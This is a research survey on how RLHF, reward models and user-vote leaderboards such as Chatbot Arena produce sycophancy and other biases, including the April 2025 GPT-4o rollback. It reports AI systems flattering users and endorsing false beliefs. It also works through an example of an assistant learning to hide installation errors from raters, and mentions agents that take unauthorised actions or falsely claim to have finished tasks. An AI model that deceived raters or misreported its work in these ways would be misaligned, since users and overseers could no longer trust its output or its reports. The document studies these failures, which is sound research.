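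If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model has learned them perfectly from unlimited comparisons, then $B(x)$ is the average score of endorsements minus the average score of corrections. The learned reward is therefore higher on average for endorsements exactly when $B(x)$ is positive, and in that case sufficiently light training will make endorsements more common.

If the choices don't quite fit the Bradley–Terry model, $B(x)$ has to be far enough above zero to outweigh the errors. For example, if every win probability lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the result is guaranteed when $B(x)$ is above 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing endorsement about 55.5% of the time.

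One type of answer can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the rest are crude and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose endorsement in 54% of pairs. But the crude answers lose so often that the average log-odds of an endorsement beating a correction are −0.09, so the reward model scores endorsements slightly lower on average.

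Even then, the average score predicts only the effect of very light training. With the same numbers and a model that endorses the belief 30% of the time, training at $\beta = 2$ raises the rate to 46%. The training removes crude endorsements and makes tactful ones more common. Wen and colleagues observed a similar change in a reading-comprehension model, whose false arguments became more coherent after RLHF.

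Raters may favour answers that agree with the user, whichever side of a debate the user is on, so collecting prompts from people on both sides won't remove this bias. One cause may be that raters find agreement kinder. Another is that raters who share the user's misconception will think an answer endorsing it is right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that using separate raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models.

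### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer. One asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user objected to the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three open reward models then scored the answers. They had been trained on human comparisons and had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

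The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user objected to an answer than when the user suggested one. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that people usually preferred a correction to a false reply.

The researchers next checked whether the tilt predicted behaviour. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimisation, much like a larger $\beta$. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The answers came from a different model than the one used to measure the tilt, so the test is reasonably independent.

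They also compared an SFT model with a PPO-tuned version of it, which was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts. Most of the tilts favoured correction, so counting them wouldn't have predicted this result. The tilts towards agreement may have been larger, or the PPO model may have been trained on a reward whose tilts differed from those of the three they measured, but one pair of models isn't enough to tell which.

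The figure of 30% to 40% is also uncertain. The researchers produced the two kinds of answer by telling the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The answers may therefore have differed in warmth or length as well as in agreement, and the researchers didn't control for either. Some prompts also don't contain much of a mistake, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

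### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics gives the smallest change to the reward that would keep training from increasing agreement. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty $\kappa$ from the score of any answer that endorses it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \kappa A, \qquad \kappa = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $A$ is 1 for an endorsement and 0 otherwise. In the 62-to-38 example, $\kappa$ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the score gap, so the endorsement rate stays at 30% however strong the training is. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that endorse the belief no more often than the starting model, the corrected model is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. The correction doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had.

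They prove that the change is minimal but didn't train a model with it, so its practical drawbacks are unknown. One of their lemmas gives the theoretical loss in reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, as $1/\beta$ times the divergence between the corrected and uncorrected models. In the worked example, the loss is 0.06 points at $\beta = 2$ and 0.23 at $\beta = 10$. The model would have earned all of that reward by endorsing a false belief, so losing it doesn't harm the user.

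In practice, a user could lose more than that. The method needs a detector that can tell which answers endorse the user's belief, which is hard because people often imply agreement without stating it. If the detector mistakes sympathy for agreement, the model will learn to be less sympathetic. The model may also learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. A penalty on all agreement would discourage the model from confirming true beliefs, so the developer also has to know which prompts contain false ones, and that knowledge is close to an answer key for those prompts.

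Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this form. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to detect sycophantic answers, and subtracted its score from the reward. To test the penalty, they asked a model for feedback on 300 poems. The user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive.

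As the number of replies to choose from grew to 32, the feedback picked by the ordinary reward model depended more on the user's opinion, while the feedback picked with the penalty depended less on it. Papadatos and Freedman set the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb, so that it varied about three-quarters as much across replies as the reward did, and they left testing for any loss of quality to later work. Since there is no correct verdict on a poem, the test shows that the penalty made feedback more consistent, not that it made feedback more accurate.

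### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters discussed so far could see everything they were choosing between. But when a model does a task with software tools, the rater often sees only a log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever option has the higher expected value under that belief. A standard reward model trained on such choices learns how good the work looks to the rater.

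Their simplest example is an assistant that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics card for calculation, while a rater reads the log. The assistant can add a short command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers. The rater believes that such a log hides a failure with probability $q$. In the table, stopping after the drivers scores 0, a failed installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further $r$.

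| What the assistant did | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | Nothing about CUDA | 0 | $-q(5+r)$ |
| Tried and failed openly | An error | −5 | −5 |
| Tried, failed and hid the error | Nothing about CUDA | $-(5+r)$ | $-q(5+r)$ |

A hidden failure looks better to a rater than an open one when $q(5+r) < 5$, or $q < 5/(5+r)$. If $r$ is 1, this holds for any $q$ below 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the assistant is hiding a failure still values the silent log at −4.8, slightly above the −5 for an honest error message. This is reasonable, since there's a 20% chance that nothing went wrong, but training on such ratings teaches the assistant to suppress errors.

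More suspicion from the rater doesn't always help. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values it at −5.4, which is lower than an open failure. The assistant therefore learns to attempt the installation, which usually fails, because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

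Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, in which the model's work looks better than the best possible work would and raters overestimate its quality by more. They call the second overjustification, in which the model gives up real value to keep raters from underestimating its work. Another case of overjustification involves NumPy, a Python library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If raters doubt that a silent installation happened, the assistant learns to print a long log that they don't want to read, and if they assume too readily that it did, the assistant learns to skip the installation.

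Their main theorem says that one of these two problems must appear whenever the work that looks best is not the work that is best. Methods that train directly on ranked pairs, without a reward model, are also affected because they optimise the same apparent value. The researchers count a system as deceptive if it regularly produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so the result doesn't depend on the model intending to deceive anyone.

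The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that raters choose by expected value, with some random noise. The last two assumptions favor RLHF. The proof also assumes that raters don't know which model produced the work. Raters who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaved would know how often it hid errors, and the gap between apparent and true value would disappear. The theory doesn't cover models that tell the rater directly how the work went, which chatbots do all the time.

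A developer could try to correct for what raters can't see by including their beliefs about the hidden part of the work in the reward model. In simulations of four cases from the two examples, this led to the best behaviour in three, while standard training failed in all four. The paper attributes one of the three successes to luck. The fourth case failed because the rankings didn't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so raters' comparisons can't show which they would prefer. The method also requires knowing each rater's beliefs, which is easy in a simulation but very hard with people.

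### Whether learned judges share people's tastes

These predictions assume that the learned reward accurately reflects what raters prefer, given what they saw. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by giving the same pairs of answers to people and to models. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as extra length, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other so that the effects of rewriting itself were similar in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice was used.

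The table compares their choices with those of four open reward models.

| Added feature | People chose that answer | Reward models scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |
| Lists and other structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | About as often as people, or slightly less |

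The researchers also asked three general-purpose language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge the answers directly. These judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so choosing the sycophantic answer wasn't necessarily a factual mistake, but the judges still favored agreement much more than the people they stood in for.

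The results for length suggest that the reward model causes some failures blamed on raters. People in this study chose the longer answer only a third of the time when the extra words added nothing, so padding in a tuned model's answers need not mean that people like long answers. In ordinary comparisons, longer answers often contain more information, as they did in OpenAI's summarisation work, so raters may choose them for their content. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward length itself. Training against it would then tend to lengthen answers even though people would prefer the shorter ones.

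Jargon shows a similar pattern. In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. The models' 47.5% is no higher than that, so the jargon result does not support Bharadwaj and colleagues' conclusion that reward models amplify such small imbalances. The models seem instead to have learned a preference that made sense when technical words came with expert content, and applied it even where the content was the same. People no longer preferred jargon when it was the only difference.

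Structure is different because people themselves prefer it. They chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time in the training data, and their preference for it in the controlled pairs was about as strong as the reward models' bias toward it. If a tuned model answers everything with bullet points, its raters' preferences probably explain much of that habit.

Sycophancy is harder to trace to either the raters or the reward model. Reward models chose the agreeable answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on about 41% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. A reward model can therefore choose agreeable answers about as often as its raters do while reacting to quite different things.

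The samples were small, and people didn't always agree, particularly about length. The vagueness test used research questions about language processing, which needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged the answers themselves.

Retraining the reward models gives some evidence that they were the source of the problem. The researchers took existing pairs, added the unwanted feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep scoring the other answer higher. Doing this for length, jargon and vagueness together made the models score the longer answer higher 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and the one with jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. Developers can therefore correct some of these biases without collecting new human judgements. Retraining against sycophancy made the models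 choose agreeable answers less often than people did. Their disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although a change that small could easily be chance.

The results for language-model judges suggest that a general-purpose model asked only which answer is better may favour agreement more than people do. This complicates a proposal in "How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy", which treats its analysis as a reason to replace human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by other models, on the grounds that these wouldn't inherit raters' biases. Explicit rules might help. But if a developer trained on a model judge's choices, the covariance theorem would apply to those choices as it does to people's. If the developer used the judge only to test the finished model, the test might count an increase in sycophancy as an improvement.

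## Votes and ratings from deployed systems

People also judge models while using them for their own purposes, by voting on a public site or pressing a thumbs-up button. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these users know what they meant to ask. But they often can't check the answer any better than a contractor could, and they have no guidelines for putting truthfulness or safety first.

### How Arena ranks models

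*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how Arena ranks models from user votes. Anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models. The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, with one score for each model instead of one for each output.

Arena finds the scores that best fit all the votes, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead to 51%. Two models that have never been paired directly can still be compared through shared opponents, as the small InstructGPT model and GPT-3 were.

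The site originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. That suits players who improve over time, but it makes a model's rating depend on the order of the votes. LMSYS, the group then running the site, reported in a 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, that fitting all the votes together gave much more stable ratings. It had about 130,000 votes at the time. In a later conference presentation, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted over 1.5 million votes and named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric. By that standard, a ranking is right if it reflects what users liked, whether or not the answers were true.

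### Adjusting for length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked higher than many people expected, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether style explained this. They added the length of the answers and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to the regression.

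$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores, $z_k$ measures how much more of feature $k$ A's answer has than B's, and $w_k$ measures how strongly users favour that feature. For length, $z_k$ is based on the difference in tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both answers. This ratio is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, which also differ by 20.

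Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If the winner's longer answers account for 0.3 of that gap, adjusting for length leaves 0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

Length mattered much more than the other three features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a set of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B came third.

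The adjustment can remove credit for quality along with credit for length. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so the regression attributes some of the answer's quality to its length. The adjustment can also remove too little credit, because it omits tone, confidence and agreement with the user, all of which influenced raters in the experiments on sycophancy and assertiveness. An adjusted score is probably a better guide to content than a raw one, but it still measures what users liked.

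Other sites have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time matters because users may prefer whichever answer appears first.

Arena was still publishing a style-adjusted table for text models in 2026. The user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in the site's top ten but missing from the published data, and an Arena maintainer added it. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a feature launched on 30 July 2026 ranks models without new votes, using reward models based on millions of past votes. Such a ranking could add the reward models' own errors to the voters'. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, reward models favoured padded answers that people had mostly rejected.

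### Citations that win votes

Models that search the web can cite their sources, which should make their answers easier to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect votes. Between March and May 2025, they ran a separate section of Arena for models with web search and collected 12,652 votes on 13 models.

Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model split each answer into claims, then checked whether the cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to each claim. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 in users' choices, and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, so there was no sign that users penalised them.

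Most voters probably didn't open the cited pages, since doing so would have exposed many of these mismatches. The claims weren't necessarily false, though. Some were inferences that went slightly beyond the source, and others may have been true but badly sourced. The analysis is also correlational, so users may have voted for answers with many irrelevant citations because those answers were more thorough in other ways.

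Users also tended to favour answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and found that Wikipedia was often too broad for the question or out of date, so this pattern doesn't necessarily show that users disregarded accuracy. In one case, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

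Votes seem to carry some information about factual accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in Arena's ordinary text section, with citations hidden. Overall, users preferred the search version 143 times and the other version 156 times, with 245 ties. On factual questions, though, they significantly favoured the search version, and answer length affected votes less than half as much as it did overall. The researchers attribute the preference to the search version's precise dates, names and statistics, but they didn't check whether those details were correct, and such details can win votes just by making an answer look well informed.

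*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical essay, concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find outputs. This conclusion fits the result on citations well but is a bit too strong given the result on factual questions.

### A version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version it had entered on Arena was different from the one people could download. Meta had tuned the Arena version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", for chat.

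In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena objected that Meta should have made it clearer that its model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to tighten its rules and released more than 2,000 of the model's contests with the prompts, answers and votes. In these contests, the model wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

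Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* criticises the company but acknowledges that Arena's rules didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had used the model's full name, including the word "Experimental". However, Meta hadn't said that the results didn't apply to the public version.

Arena then tested the public version, and AiNews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two versions probably ranked so differently because of how Meta had tuned them. No one published a comparison of their accuracy at the time, so the case doesn't show whether the version that users liked was also less truthful.

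Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public. Another version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, narrows this to developers' own foundation models that are available worldwide.

### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer who tests many versions on Arena and publishes only the best score has an advantage even if no version is mislabelled. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million contests and found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, while Google tested 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

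Part of the advantage is luck, because a score based on a limited number of votes contains random error, and the highest of several scores is likely to be one that the error raised. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

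Arena replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't address the complaint that a developer could keep the higher score.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues' simulations put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected in its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that such a result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions are assumed to vary. Using real votes and identical models, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

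A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. With 3,000 votes, the score of a model that wins about half its contests has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would score, on average, 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. That advantage means winning 52% of contests instead of 50%, but scores are often so close that it could move a model up several places. The advantage should also disappear as new users vote.

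Real versions of a model differ, however, so a developer who picks the one with the highest score will often pick the one users really prefer. Arena finds this acceptable because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will tailor models to Arena without improving them more generally. New votes can't settle this disagreement, because if users like longer answers, the version that gives the longest answers out of 27 may keep its lead however many more users vote.

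Singh and colleagues tried to measure this kind of tailoring by training a model on different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that real users would have voted for the model more often. It does suggest that training on Arena data can improve performance on Arena-style prompts without much general benefit.

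The last part of the dispute was about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could run them. Arena said that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% reported in the paper. The gap was mostly due to which models each side counted as open. The paper's final version attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose parameters are public, or 38.6% in total.

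Arena agreed to some changes, including stating explicitly that every developer may test several versions and marking retired models. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, also doubted the rankings. He had found a top-ranked Gemini model disappointing and the lower-ranked Claude 3.5 excellent, and had noticed small models with little real-world knowledge near the top. This is one expert's experience, but his last observation resembles what Gudibande and colleagues found when crowd workers rated small models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

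### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A week after the release, it published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

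OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

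The reweighting formula from the theory of RLHF shows how small changes can combine in this way. As an illustration, suppose 5% of a model's answers are flattering, and three separate changes each raise the score of flattering answers by 0.1 points. At an optimisation strength of 10, any one change multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 2.7, which raises the share of flattering answers to about 12%. All three together multiply the odds by 20 and raise the share to 51%. OpenAI would have to retrain the model without each of its actual changes in turn to find out how much each contributed, and it doesn't report having done so.

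Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those for behaviour. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which they hadn't been explicitly asked to look for.

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It therefore had to weigh its users' approval against a few testers' unease. It gave more weight to the users' approval, and later called that the wrong decision.

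The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, also helped reveal it, perhaps because many more people had now used the model for longer and could say what they disliked.

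In its first post, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting feedback. It later promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers' impressions more weight, and let some users try updates early and give direct feedback.

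The A/B test may well have been accurate. If users do like an agreeable model at first, a larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

### Ratings of advice that users regretted

Users who approve of advice when they receive it may not still approve after acting on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic by looking for conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, that might weaken users' judgement. These were of three kinds: conversations that could give users false beliefs, those in which users left moral judgements to Claude, and those in which they left personal decisions or actions to it. The researchers use the term "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards.

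Serious cases were rare. A language model classified 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 as having severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. In some, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to agree with people who thought they were being followed. In others, it wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic partners.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In some, the user's messages showed that the harm had actually occurred. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

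| Type of conversation | Thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for harm, all three kinds | Above average |
| User had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User had made a judgement against their own values | Well below average |
| User had acted against their own values | Well below average |

Users who regretted their actions often said so. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money. They had no reason to give a low rating because they didn't know anything had gone wrong.

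The low ratings are less surprising because the researchers used regret as one sign of a harmful action. The table compares different conversations and doesn't follow the same people over time, so it can't show that a particular user approved of some advice and later changed their mind. It also doesn't show how users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human labels more than 95% of the time, but that is fairly easy to achieve on a four-level scale.

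The result for false beliefs is more troubling for anyone who trains models on ratings. Asking for ratings later might catch advice that users come to regret, but it wouldn't help with errors they never discover.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favor answers that encourage dependence. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more answers made little difference to how often the chosen answer encouraged dependence. Unlike users' ratings, the reward model therefore showed little preference for such answers, but it did little to filter them out either. Always picking an answer that didn't encourage dependence, when one was available, would have made them much rarer.

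### Who votes, and on which prompts

People who vote or press a rating button may differ from those who don't. Miroyan and colleagues' 11,650 users came from 136 countries, but they voted in only about half of their conversations. When three experts judged 100 of the pairs of responses that users had voted on, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. The disagreement probably comes partly from users' mistakes and partly from things about the request that only the user knew.

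The choice of prompts can also change the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well without search as with it in Arena's ordinary text section, where people often ask for help with programming or creative writing. In the search section, where people more often look things up, users chose the version without search 90 times and its opponents 126 times, with 99 ties. Those opponents also included other companies' models, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

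Changes over time are even harder to explain. In the ratings data that Anthropic studied, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, rising sharply around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued for months. It also appeared within the riskiest subjects, such as relationships, so a shift in topics can't explain all of it. Vulnerable users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent fewer ratings about them, which would make the worrying conversations a larger share of those rated.

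Arena randomly chooses which models a user sees, so a consistent lead is good evidence that those users preferred one model's answers. But nobody assigns citations or length at random, so it is much harder to tell which feature of the answers won the votes. For this reason, Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

Even a well-run randomised trial measures only the outcome its designers chose. Users can hardly vote against actions they never see, such as an AI agent doing something without permission or claiming to have finished a task it hasn't. In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate index for agents that counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and deceptive claims of completion.
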